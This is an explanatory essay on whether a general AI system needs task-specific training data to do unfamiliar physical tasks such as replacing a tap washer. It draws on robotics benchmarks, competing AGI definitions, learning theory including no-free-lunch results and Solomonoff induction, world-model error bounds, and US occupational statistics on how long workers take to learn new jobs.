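# Must an AGI be trained on every task it performs? General intelligence and unseen physical tasks

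## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, nearly any task a human adult can. Today's AI systems get their abilities from training, which adjusts a program to fit very large numbers of examples. Researchers disagree about whether an AGI would need examples of each task it is later given, or whether it could work out a new task from general knowledge, reasoning, a short instruction and a little practice. The disagreement matters most for physical work, where examples are hard to collect because a person usually has to steer a robot through the job again and again to record them.

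For example, a householder might ask a capable system with a robot body to replace the washer in a dripping tap, in a house the system has never seen. It would have to find the stop valve and close it, drain the pipe, take off the handle, undo the nut underneath without twisting the pipework, swap the worn rubber washer for one of the right size, and put everything back. General knowledge covers the outline of this job, but not where the stop valve is in this house or how firmly limescale has stuck this nut in place.

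Someone who says that the system "must be trained" for the job could mean three different things:

- Tap washers must appear in the training set, the stock of examples from which the developer built the system before anyone used it.
- Somebody must supply task-specific data (examples, demonstrations or practice of this very task) before the system does useful work, whether in the laboratory or the day before.
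- The system must learn something while it does the job.

The claim about the training set is false of people. Nobody's upbringing includes every task of adult life, and many people have changed their first washer by following a leaflet, which is not task-specific data because it describes the task without being an instance of it. The claim about learning on the job is true of people, almost trivially, since even a plumber with thirty years' practice finds out by feel how tight a particular nut is. What people need beforehand varies with the task. A reasonably handy adult can change a washer without practice, but nobody would trust the same adult to work on a gas main with only a leaflet. The dispute is therefore over data supplied in advance: how much, of what kind, at what cost and for which tasks. People can easily lose sight of this because admitting that a machine would learn something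 on the job can sound like admitting that the job had to be in its training set.

### When the learning happens

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer sets the weights using a large and varied body of data, without aiming at any single later task. Fine-tuning changes the weights further, using data for a particular task. With in-context learning, the model picks up the task from material in its current input, such as a page of a manual or a worked example, and its weights don't change.

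In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) use a typical method for training robots. They pretrained three models on a public collection of robot demonstrations. Then they recorded 10 new demonstrations for each of two tasks, including putting a carrot on a plate, and 50 for each of two others, including turning a pot upright. They fine-tuned the models on the old and new data together. Tens of demonstrations per task is far less than pretraining uses, but someone still had to collect this task-specific data.

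Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, that many current systems learn only during training or in context. They say a robust system should also acquire and keep new skills over time. A robot that relied on in-context learning alone and saved no notes would approach a second tap next month exactly as it approached the first.

Researchers also classify attempts by how many demonstrations the model gets at the time. A zero-shot attempt has none, a one-shot attempt has one, and a few-shot attempt has a few. This count excludes pretraining data, so a model can succeed zero-shot at a task that appeared many times in pretraining. An unseen task, however, has no task-specific data anywhere in training. Physical tasks are harder to classify because written instructions don't record the movements involved. A model pretrained on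 the web's many explanations of how to change a washer has descriptions of the job but no data from doing it.

Some writers doubt that prompting a model should count as the model adapting. Kriuk (2026) argues in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that choosing a prompt, like choosing fine-tuning settings, is a design decision a person makes for the system, so the human "has been moved, not removed." This objection has force when each new job needs an engineer and a dataset for fine-tuning, but it seems weak when a person only gives plain instructions. A householder who tells a plumber where the stop valve is has also specified something, and we don't consider the plumber less capable for needing to be told.

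Robotics adds a few terms. A policy is the function that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Gao and colleagues write it as π(a | oⁿ, l), the probability of each action *a* given the latest *n* camera observations *o* and an instruction *l*. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a model that already handles images and text, with robot motions as its output. A world model predicts what will happen next, often given an action, so a system can check the predicted result of turning the spanner before turning it. A world action model predicts future video together with the actions that would produce it. Demonstrations for all of these often come from teleoperation, where a person controls the robot remotely. For *LocoManiLab* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues had operators steer a humanoid using virtual-reality headsets, and collected 51.5 hours of motion in simulation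 and about nine hours on a real robot.

### Five grades of novelty

"Unseen" is as loose a word as "trained". A task can be new to a system in at least five ways.

- **New object or place.** The job is familiar and the thing or the room is not: another make of tap, in another bathroom.
- **New combination of known steps.** The system has closed valves, undone nuts and fitted rubber seals, but never all in one job.
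- **New goal reached by known motions.** Asked to stop a door rattling, the system folds a piece of card and pushes it into the gap. It has folded and pushed before, never for this purpose.
- **New motion or contact.** The job calls for a movement or a force the system has never produced, such as planing a board, or scraping limescale off a brass valve seat without scoring it.
- **New body or tool.** The system has a different arm or gripper, or picks up its first basin wrench, a tool whose jaw sits at the far end of a long shaft.

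The grades run roughly from easier to harder, and they overlap. *Physical Words* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, reports trials with unseen backgrounds, unseen objects and unseen positions. In one task, the robot had to pick up a sheet of A4 paper and put it in a basket. For the unseen objects, the testers replaced the sheet with napkins, masks, notebooks and tennis balls. These trials all belong under new object or place, since the goal never changed. But a gripper cannot pick up a tennis ball the way it picks up a sheet of paper, so the tennis ball trials also partly test new motion or contact.

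Gao and colleagues call the measurement of generalisation "the Wild West of modern robotics", because each research group chooses its own changes and conditions. To fix this, they first define a task as a range of starting states, an instruction and a rule for success. A change to the task is visual if the first camera images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. One change can be several of these at once. For example, replacing a carrot with a courgette alters the image, the wording and the grip.

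From this, Gao and colleagues derive 22 kinds of change, and most of the physical ones fit the five grades. Changing the carrot's size or moving it counts as a new object or place. Putting it in the sink instead of on the plate is a new goal. Going from "pick bottle" to "rotate bottle" can require a new motion, and fitting a new gripper gives the robot a new body. Their scheme leaves out new combinations of steps because they restricted it to short tasks and set aside the reordering of steps. It does include rewording an instruction, which the grades leave out because nothing physical changes.

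The behavioural test is a useful dividing line. In 885 trials on real robots, the three models did better with purely visual changes than with changes that called for different behaviour, though shifts in camera angle were the main exception. Those models are now dated, but the gap is much wider in a newer test. Wang and colleagues ran twelve policies on a simulated humanoid in household scenes. The policy DM0.5 succeeded 90.1% of the time on single-skill tasks from its training, and 83.0% of the time under heavy changes to textures, lighting, camera and clutter. Its success rate was 16.3% on single-skill tasks absent from its training, even in familiar rooms. Either of the last two figures could be described as performance under "unseen" conditions.

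The new tasks behind the 16.3% figure came from the same household suite as the old ones (moving about, opening, picking, placing, turning things over), so most of them probably required new goals or new pairings of skill and object, with few new motions. The tests in unseen rooms also changed the task, so readers cannot tell which change caused the low scores there.

### What the rival definitions of AGI imply

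In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither had offered a definition, and no generally accepted test exists. The coffee test, one of the older proposals, is attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and requires a machine to walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee. This mostly tests whether the machine can work in a new place, with some recombining of familiar steps, so a pass would reveal little about whether it can perform new motions.

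OpenAI's charter, which dates to 2018 according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify how the systems acquire this ability. A company could in principle record demonstrations for every common occupation, train one enormous model on them and meet the definition with a system that never learns anything after release. Under this definition, an AGI might therefore need every task in its training set. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues, however, that finite resources rule out a system with broad, high performance if its makers aim at performance directly and neglect adaptation.

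Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, include learning in their definition of AGI. They mean "something like" AI that can "quickly and affordably be trained" to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. A robot that watches one repair, practises for an afternoon and then works at a plumber's rates fits this definition, while one that needs a new team of teleoperators for each trade probably does not. They don't specify how quick the training must be. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, quote the full definition and use it for their forecast, but their abstract drops the training clause and refers to AI that "can perform" nearly all valuable tasks, which is close to OpenAI's version.

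ARC Prize, which runs puzzle and game tests based on this principle, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can." The idea goes back to the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, allowing for the learner's experience and its priors, meaning what it assumes or knows before it sees any data on the task. Sample efficiency, a related term, is how little experience of a task a learner needs to reach a given level. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures efficiency by counting the moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game on first contact. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, though ARC Prize does not call it an AGI.

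This definition sets a human standard for instruction too. If a novice needs a leaflet and ruins two washers before getting it right, a machine may do the same. It is harder to decide where to start counting a machine's experience. ARC Prize starts when the system first encounters the game and does not count pretraining. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first. One could answer that a human adult also brings decades of experience to the tap, and nobody counts that as part of learning to change a washer. In the same article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the early language models, arguing that they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

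These definitions measure different things, not the same thing more or less strictly. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that task output and learning efficiency are different quantities, so a system can pass by the first and fail by the second. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and found that it held only under a performance-based definition. He did the scoring alone, and his evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the verdict may be out of date, but the distinction between output and learning efficiency still holds.

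Definitions also differ on whether an AGI needs physical skills. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, so a system that could talk the householder through the repair but could not hold a spanner might still qualify. They do require the ability to keep learning new information, as one of ten components. Burnell and colleagues include motor control, and list learning by watching and learning by practice among the abilities an AGI should have. They also quote an early definition, from a book by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, that required systems to be able to learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were built.

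A system can therefore need some instruction and still be an AGI under either ARC Prize's definition or Schukraft and Favaloro's. A robot could still qualify if it asks where the stop valve is and spoils a washer before repairing the tap correctly. A robot that needs four hundred recorded tap repairs fails ARC Prize's definition, because no person needs that many. It meets Schukraft and Favaloro's only if the recordings are quick and cheap to get.

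## What theory says about doing a task without examples of it

The claim that an AGI could change a tap washer without training on tap washers depends on three premises. The first is that tasks share structure, so nuts, valves and rubber seals behave in much the same way in taps, radiators and garden hoses. The second is that a learner can pick up that structure from other tasks. The third is that a learner who has done so can work out a plan from a description of the goal. If all three are true, general knowledge and an instruction can replace task-specific data. Philosophers have argued for nearly three centuries over whether experience justifies any conclusion about new cases, and mathematicians have since worked out fairly exactly what a learner must assume to draw one.

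### Does experience carry over to new cases?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out that past experience never proves anything about the next case. Every nut a plumber has turned may have loosened anticlockwise, but the next one may not, since some gas fittings have left-hand threads. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains that it is circular to answer that nature has been regular so far, because we can only check that the future resembles the past by using induction.

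The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the difficulty worse with an invented colour word. A thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and first examined later. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be green and also the prediction that they will be blue. Our reason for dismissing the second prediction must therefore be something we already believed about which patterns are likely to continue.

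Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version of the no-free-lunch theorems that needs only counting. Suppose a rule assigns one of *k* outputs to each of *n* inputs, and a learner has seen the right output for *m* of them. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ different rules fit everything it has seen. For any input it has not seen, those rules split evenly among the *k* possible outputs.

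In one example, there are 19 inputs and 19 outputs, numbered from 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with numbers wrapping round after 18 as hours do on a clock, also fits all three observations and sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit, and they split evenly among the 19 possible outputs for 0, with about 15 quintillion giving each.

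In another version, every learner gets, on average, exactly 50% of unseen cases right across all possible yes-or-no classification problems, no better than tossing a coin. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that people often cite such results to argue that each problem needs its own specially designed learner. They disagree because the average gives every conceivable rule equal weight, and almost all of these rules have no pattern.

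Goldblum and colleagues measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. At most about one in 500,000 random strings of bits has a program even 20 bits shorter than the string itself. When the researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of ordinary datasets, the labels shrank far more than random labels plausibly could. They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks into the shape of images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks generalised well, although the tables had no spatial layout. Language models, even ones with random, untrained weights, assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones.

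So the theorems don't rule out a general learner in a world with patterns. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that some learners do beat others on average if simpler rules are more likely than complicated ones. But the experiments used labels, tables and number sequences, so they are only indirect evidence that the forces in a seized nut resemble those in other nuts.

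The theorems don't support the case for task-specific data either. If every rule were equally likely, no one could learn anything about the next tap from recordings of four hundred tap repairs. Anyone who trusts the recordings is already assuming that taps are alike. The remaining disagreement is about whether the similarity extends only from one tap to another or also from radiators to taps.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner can't discover from experience alone which patterns to expect, because learning how to learn is also a learning problem and the same counting argument applies. They imagine an endless population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule, in which a wrong answer is fatal. If the first generation contains every rule in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days of testing do no better than chance on the fourth. They do better only if simple rules were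 more common at the start. A learner therefore needs some prior that doesn't come from experience, which people get from evolution and machines get from their design.

### An ideal learner, and why nobody can build it

The obvious candidate for that prior is a preference for simple explanations. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff gave this preference a precise form. Imagine giving a computer a program made of random bits. The probability that its output starts with the sequence *x* is

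M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

where the sum covers every program *p* whose output starts with *x*, leaving out programs with surplus bits at the end. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next symbol, Solomonoff's method compares the value of M for each way the sequence could continue.

Rathmanner and Hutter set out the main guarantee. Suppose the sequence comes from a process μ, which may involve chance but whose probabilities some program can compute. Then

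Σₜ E[(M(next | past) − μ(next | past))²] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + O(1)

The bracket is the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the next symbol, summed over the possible symbols. E averages over the sequences μ might produce, and the outer sum runs over infinitely many time steps *t*. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and O(1) is a constant that depends on the choice of computer. Since the right-hand side doesn't grow with time, the total error is finite even for an endless sequence.

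A similar bound applies to deterministic processes. Ignoring the constant, if the shortest program for the sequence is 1,000 bits long, the method can assign the correct next symbol a probability below one half at most 1,386 times. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) summarizes the result by saying that prediction succeeds once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the program that generates it.

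Another bound in Rathmanner and Hutter's treatise bears more directly on unseen tasks. It limits the errors still to come after *n* observations, and its main term is K(μ | x₁…xₙ), the length of the shortest program for μ given everything observed so far as input. Their example is a picture that takes a million bits to describe and then repeats forever. The bound is on the order of a million errors before the first showing but only a few after it, because "repeat that picture" is a very short program.

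The same reasoning applies to a new task if the observations are everything a system has learned so far and the task is what comes next. If the system already knows about threads, pipes and rubber, a tap may add only a little to the description, so the bound on further errors is low. The bound is nearly as high as for a beginner if the task has almost nothing in common with what the system has learned. This gives mathematical form to the idea that tasks can be more or less new. But a single wrong prediction about a stop valve can flood a kitchen, and the bound counts prediction errors regardless of how much damage they do.

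No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method. Calculating M would require knowing which programs will ever produce *x*, and no procedure can determine this for every program. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a more general argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If someone wrote a program that learned every computable pattern, a second program could run it at each step and output whichever symbol the first program rated less likely. The second program's output would be a computable pattern that the first program never learns. Every learner that anyone can build must therefore miss some computable patterns.

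Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Rathmanner and Hutter treat the method as a gold standard. They compare it to perfect play in chess, which nobody can compute but good programs approximate. Sterkenburg is more sceptical. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites his finding that no computable approximation can keep any of the method's optimality properties. He also stresses that simplicity depends on the computer chosen, because the complexity of a given sequence can differ by any amount between two machines. Ebtekar and colleagues try to deal with this by giving the programs access to everything the learner already has, so that "simple" means quick to describe using those resources. The guarantee is only suggestive for today's systems. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that it does not automatically extend to transformers,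 the type of network behind most language models.

### What other tasks can teach

Solomonoff's learner has unlimited computing power and a prior that covers everything. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) studies a more ordinary learner that has to acquire a useful prior from a limited number of related tasks.

In Baxter's model, tasks come at random from an "environment", a probability distribution over tasks. The learner sees *n* tasks and *m* examples of each, and uses them to choose a hypothesis space, a restricted set of possible solutions intended to include good ones for later tasks too. For example, a learner that has studied many handwritten characters might restrict itself to solutions that ignore small rotations, which would help with any character. Baxter proves that if *n* and *m* are large enough, a space that works well on the training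 tasks will, with high probability, also contain good solutions to new tasks from the same environment.

For neural networks that learn a shared set of features, the number of examples required per task is of order

a + b/n

where *a* is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already had the right features, and *b* measures how many feature sets it has to choose among. With made-up values of 10 for *a* and 10,000 for *b*, and ignoring constants, a learner with one task needs about 10,000 examples of it. With 100 tasks it needs 110 of each, and with 10,000 tasks only 11. In an experiment that Baxter describes, a system learned a way of measuring similarity from a subset of 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 characters it had never seen.

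This result supports, with some reservations, the premise that a learner can pick up shared structure from other tasks. However many tasks the learner has seen, the number of examples per task never falls below *a*. The guarantee also covers only tasks from the same environment. Another bathroom, or another order of familiar steps, probably qualifies. A robot with a new kind of hand might not, and a developer can't use the mathematics to determine where the environment ends. Finally, the result concerns average error, so if the best available solutions have an average error of 2%, up to one new task in ten could still have an error of 20% or more.

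The minimum of *a* examples doesn't show that every learner needs task-specific data, because Baxter's learner can find out what the task is only from examples. The examples serve to select one solution from the space, and an instruction can also do that if the learner understands it. Someone who can already read handwriting doesn't need ten samples to learn that a letter "is like an *o* with a stroke through it".

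### Planning for a goal the system never trained on

The remaining premise is that a description of the goal is enough to produce a plan. The best theoretical support for it comes from separating how the world responds to actions from what a demonstrator is trying to achieve. A robot's demonstrations mix the two, so a policy trained only to copy demonstrations of closing a door is little help when someone wants the same door propped open.

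A world model learns to estimate p(next state | state, action), the probability of each result of an action. These probabilities don't depend on the goal. A separate reward function, R, represents the goal by scoring states and actions. A planner then looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Changing the goal means changing R, but the model needs no further data. For example, a robot that can predict how folded card behaves in a narrow gap can plan to stop a door rattling, even if nobody has shown it how. The case for doing without task-specific data is strongest when, as here, a robot can reach a new goal with motions it already knows.

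The plan is still only as good as the model. If the model's states don't record whether a joint is watertight, the robot can't plan for a watertight joint. The search for a plan can also take too long. With 50 possible actions at each of 100 steps, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sequences. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* cites proofs that even simple forms of planning become intractable in the worst case. Planners make the search manageable with shortcuts, which depend on structure in the problem.

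The model will also contain errors. A result called the simulation lemma limits the damage they can do. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the assumptions. The model and the real world have the same states, actions and γ, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. In every state, the absolute differences between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones add up to at most ε_T, and its rewards are wrong by at most ε_R. Then, for any policy, the value predicted by the model differs from the true value by at most

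ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

When γ is close to 1, so that distant consequences matter, the square in the second term makes errors about how the world behaves much more harmful than errors about the reward. Lobel and Parr show that the formula overstates the possible error because it can count the same lost probability more than once, and they derive the best possible bound. Suppose γ is 0.99, the reward is exactly right, and the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. The original formula gives an error bound of 99, which is practically useless because the highest possible value is 100, while theirs gives about 50. If the model misplaces 0.1%, their bound falls to 9. A robot that uses the model to choose its plan can do worse than the best possible plan by up to twice these amounts.

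Even a small error rate can make a long job likely to fail. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, and any error ruins the job, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With an error rate of 0.1%, it is about 90%. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to language models, which produce text one piece at a time and can drift further off course with each piece. It recommends world models as a more promising approach, but a world model that builds each prediction on the previous one also accumulates errors.

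Checking the result of each step helps more. If the robot notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of success rises from 37% to 90% with no improvement in the model. Planning only a short way ahead has a similar benefit. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that some researchers let their models predict fewer than ten steps at a time for this reason.

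The assumption of independence is also questionable. If the robot wrongly believes that all brass nuts are soft, every step involving brass may fail together, and repeating the attempt won't help unless the robot revises the belief.

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the model must be accurate in the situations the new plan will lead to, so its training data must cover them. Data from opening and closing taps may cover a plan to leave one dripping slowly overnight, but is unlikely to cover taking one apart. The lemma therefore guarantees little for a new motion or contact, because the model's errors could be large there.

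Jiang also explains why learned models often do worse in practice than the theory suggests. Many developers train a model to make one definite prediction that is close to the truth on average, for instance in pixel colours, but such a model can still predict scenes that could never occur. This closeness is enough only when small differences in the state lead to small differences in the outcome. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) needs a similar assumption to prove its version of the lemma for continuous motion. Physical contact often breaks this assumption, since a spanner that is a millimetre out of place may slip off the nut.

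### Too many tasks to list

The number of possible tasks is another reason to doubt that an AGI could have examples of them all. Suppose a robot has 50 skills, such as closing a valve or undoing a nut, and each job consists of five of them in order, with repeats allowed. There are 50⁵, or 312.5 million, possible jobs. Recording ten one-minute demonstrations of each would take 52 million hours, or nearly 6,000 years of continuous work. Most of these sequences would be pointless, but if only one in a thousand were useful, there would still be 312,500 jobs to record. Real jobs also often have far more than five steps.

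Specifying one of these jobs is easy by comparison. Picking one out of 312.5 million takes about 28 bits of information, which a person can supply by naming five skills in order. So a very short instruction can distinguish a new combination of known steps from all the others.

A robot with all 50 skills may still fail to carry out the instruction, because each skill has to work from the state the previous one leaves. A robot that learned to undo nuts on a clean bench may fail when the nut is wet from draining the pipe. If only neighbouring steps affect each other, there are 2,500 ordered pairs of skills to get right, which is manageable. But getting the pairs right isn't enough if an early step can cause trouble much later, as when a pipe twisted at the start leaks at the end. There are far too many possible sequences of skills to train on every one, so a general system must learn to combine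 skills. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular system has learned to do so.

### Are people general?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* attacks the argument differently, by denying that even people have general intelligence. It argues that evolution made humans good at a narrow range of tasks that mattered for survival, and that we think our abilities are general because we can't see what lies outside that range. Its main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, who plays far worse than programs that are not especially hard to write. People are poor at finding their way by echoes, as bats do. The paper also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorems and to finite resources, since if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. It concludes that developers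 should build specialists, with separate systems for folding proteins and folding laundry.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. Elon Musk agreed with him. Hassabis says human brains are general in the sense that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper argues in response that real people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

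The paper has the stronger argument in that exchange, at least on unseen tasks. If a learner is allowed unlimited data, its success doesn't show whether it could do the task without examples.

A better reply is that the tasks people want done, such as mending taps, putting up shelves and diagnosing diseases, have a great deal in common, unlike tasks drawn at random from all possible ones, so the no-free-lunch average doesn't describe them. The argument from energy also assumes that each task needs its own share of energy. But in Baxter's formula, the training needed to learn the common features, *b*, is divided among all the tasks that use them, so learning how screw threads work can help with every job that involves one. The paper accepts that tasks with a shared structure can help each other, though it warns that training on conflicting tasks can make a system worse at both.

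Much of the argument for specialists still holds despite this reply, because that argument is about who performs best. A system built only for proteins may well beat a generalist at work on proteins. But a householder with a dripping tap needs only a competent repair, which a generalist could provide.

The paper does not favour training on every task either. It describes the space of possible skills as "effectively unbounded" and testing them one by one as futile. It proposes building "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and at useful tasks they cannot. It would measure success by how quickly the system learns. According to the paper, world models should help such a system manage new tasks with few or no examples. The paper rejects the word "general" but supports most of the aims of people who use it.

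### Where the information has to come from

A system still can't know things it has had no means of finding out. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an online essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of someone who mentions having three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence, however great, can work out the sex of the third from that statement. The essay adds that built-in knowledge doesn't remove this limit, because that knowledge also has to come from somewhere.

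Ebtekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much another predictor can outperform an ideal learner that has unlimited computing power and some background information. Apart from a small constant, the predictor's advantage is at most the amount of information about the data that its program already contains and the ideal learner lacks. They also prove that no short program can create such information from nothing, even by making random choices.

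A robot can get information about a new task from its prior (including everything it learned from other tasks), from instructions, or from observation during the job. Suppose the stop valve is in one of 16 cupboards, all equally likely. Finding it takes four bits of information, which the householder can supply in one sentence. Without help, the robot will open eight or nine cupboards on average to find it. If the robot knows that builders usually put the valve under the kitchen sink, it can look there first. Four hundred recordings of repairs in other houses would help only by teaching it where builders usually put the valve, which it could also have learned from a book.

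A robot can learn some things, such as how tightly a particular nut has stuck, only by trying. Trying a nut on a tap takes a few seconds and at worst damages a fitting, but the same kind of trial on a gas main could cause an explosion. Reasoning can narrow down what the robot needs to discover, but when a wrong first attempt would be disastrous, somebody has to supply the remaining information in advance through measurements, simulation or supervised practice.

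## How long workers are trained for new jobs: the official records

The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to people whose health prevents them from working. To settle a claim, officials often have to decide whether someone who can no longer do their old job could do a different one, so they need to know how long jobs take to learn. *The Physical Exertion Requirements of Unskilled Work*, a paper on the data behind these decisions, puts the benefits at $14 billion a month for 10.6 million people. The same data also show broadly how much preparation adults need to do unfamiliar work.

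### What the official scales count

Officials usually measure training with Specific Vocational Preparation (SVP), a nine-level scale that runs from a short demonstration to more than ten years. The scale comes from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government catalogue of jobs. Analysts had not reviewed 80% of the catalogue's occupations since 1977, as Vercillo, Aliff and Yent point out in *The Occupational Requirements Survey (ORS)*, a set of slides for experts who testify about jobs at benefit hearings.

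The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency for employment figures, now collects newer data on the same scale through its Occupational Requirements Survey. The bureau's *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024) defines preparation as the minimum time workers need to acquire the techniques, information and aptitude for "basic performance in a specific job". That time is the total of formal education, credentials (including licences and apprenticeships), earlier work experience and on-the-job training.

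The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey Collection Manual* (2023) gives the rules for adding up training time. General education doesn't count, so four years of high school add nothing and a four-year bachelor's degree adds two years. If a recruit takes three weeks of classes during three months of on-the-job training, the total is three months. Experience that an employer prefers but doesn't require adds nothing.

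The bureau's economists get their information from personnel managers, owners, supervisors and sometimes workers, and they observe a selection of jobs each year. For 2024, they approached 15,000 workplaces, and about 7,000 responded with details of some 26,100 jobs, representing 147.8 million workers. The survey excludes the self-employed, farm workers, federal employees and people who work for private households. It records what employers say a job requires, and the bureau does not time new workers as they learn.

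Two other classifications are less useful here. O*NET, a Labor Department database of occupations, sorts them into five Job Zones, based on the education, experience and training that workers and occupational experts report. Each zone covers a range of the SVP scale. Zone One includes all jobs that take up to three months to learn, so it doesn't distinguish a job learned in a morning from one that takes all summer.

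For its employment forecasts, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also assigns each occupation one category of on-the-job training: none, short-term (up to a month), moderate-term (up to a year), long-term (more than a year), apprenticeship, or internship and residency. Occupations in the "none" category may still require years of preparation. The bureau puts chief executives there because their preparation, a bachelor's degree and at least five years' experience, comes before they start.

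### How many jobs people can learn quickly

In 2024, 1.7% of US workers had jobs that needed only a demonstration of up to four hours. Another 34.2% had jobs that needed more than that but no more than a month. Together these groups made up 35.9% of the workforce, or about 53 million people. The bureau's release for 2025 gives no figures for preparation time, so these are its latest headline numbers.

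Vercillo and colleagues reproduce a full breakdown for 2022:

| Preparation needed | Share of workers | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 hours | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Over 4 hours, up to 1 month | 31.2% | 34.0% |
| 1 to 3 months | 4.5% | 38.5% |
| 3 to 6 months | 2.6% | 41.1% |
| 6 to 12 months | 5.1% | 46.2% |
| 1 to 2 years | 13.7% | 59.9% |
| 2 to 4 years | 20.1% | 80.0% |
| 4 to 10 years | 17.7% | 97.7% |
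| Over 10 years | 2.2% | 99.9% |

The top four levels add up to 53.7%, which matches the share of workers who needed more than a year of preparation in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Half of civilian workers required over 1 year of preparation time* (2023). The bureau advises against comparing estimates from different years, so the lower 2024 figure for short demonstrations is not evidence of a trend.

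Only 12.2% of workers needed between a month and a year of preparation. The number may be this low partly because of how employers set requirements, since they are more likely to ask for a degree or two years' experience than for nine months of training or experience.

Physical jobs range from those that need little training to those that need a lot. In 2024, about 74% of workers in food preparation and serving needed a month or less of training, as did 70% in transport and moving goods. The share was 48% in factory production, 33% in construction, and about 16% in installation, maintenance and repair. In office and administrative work, it was also 33%.

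The variety of the work probably explains much of the difference in training time. A packer repeats a few operations all day, while a repairer may find a different fault on each visit. The same pattern appears among cooks. According to *The Physical Exertion Requirements of Unskilled Work*, 89.5% of fast-food cooks have jobs that people can learn within a month, but only 48.9% of restaurant cooks do. Both work with heat, fat and knives, but restaurant cooks usually have to make many more dishes.

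### Six physical occupations in hours

Percentages of workers are a poor guide to the total amount of training, because one electrician may need as much training as fifty cleaners combined. A rough calculation for six occupations gives a better idea.

If a working year is 2,000 hours, a month is about 167. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Strength and specific vocational preparation up to 1 month* reports that 91.4% of housekeeping cleaners needed no more than a month of training in 2023. A month is therefore a high estimate for a typical cleaner, and also for a typical fast-food cook. Slightly more than half of restaurant cooks need more than a month, so three months, or 500 hours, is a reasonable guess for them.

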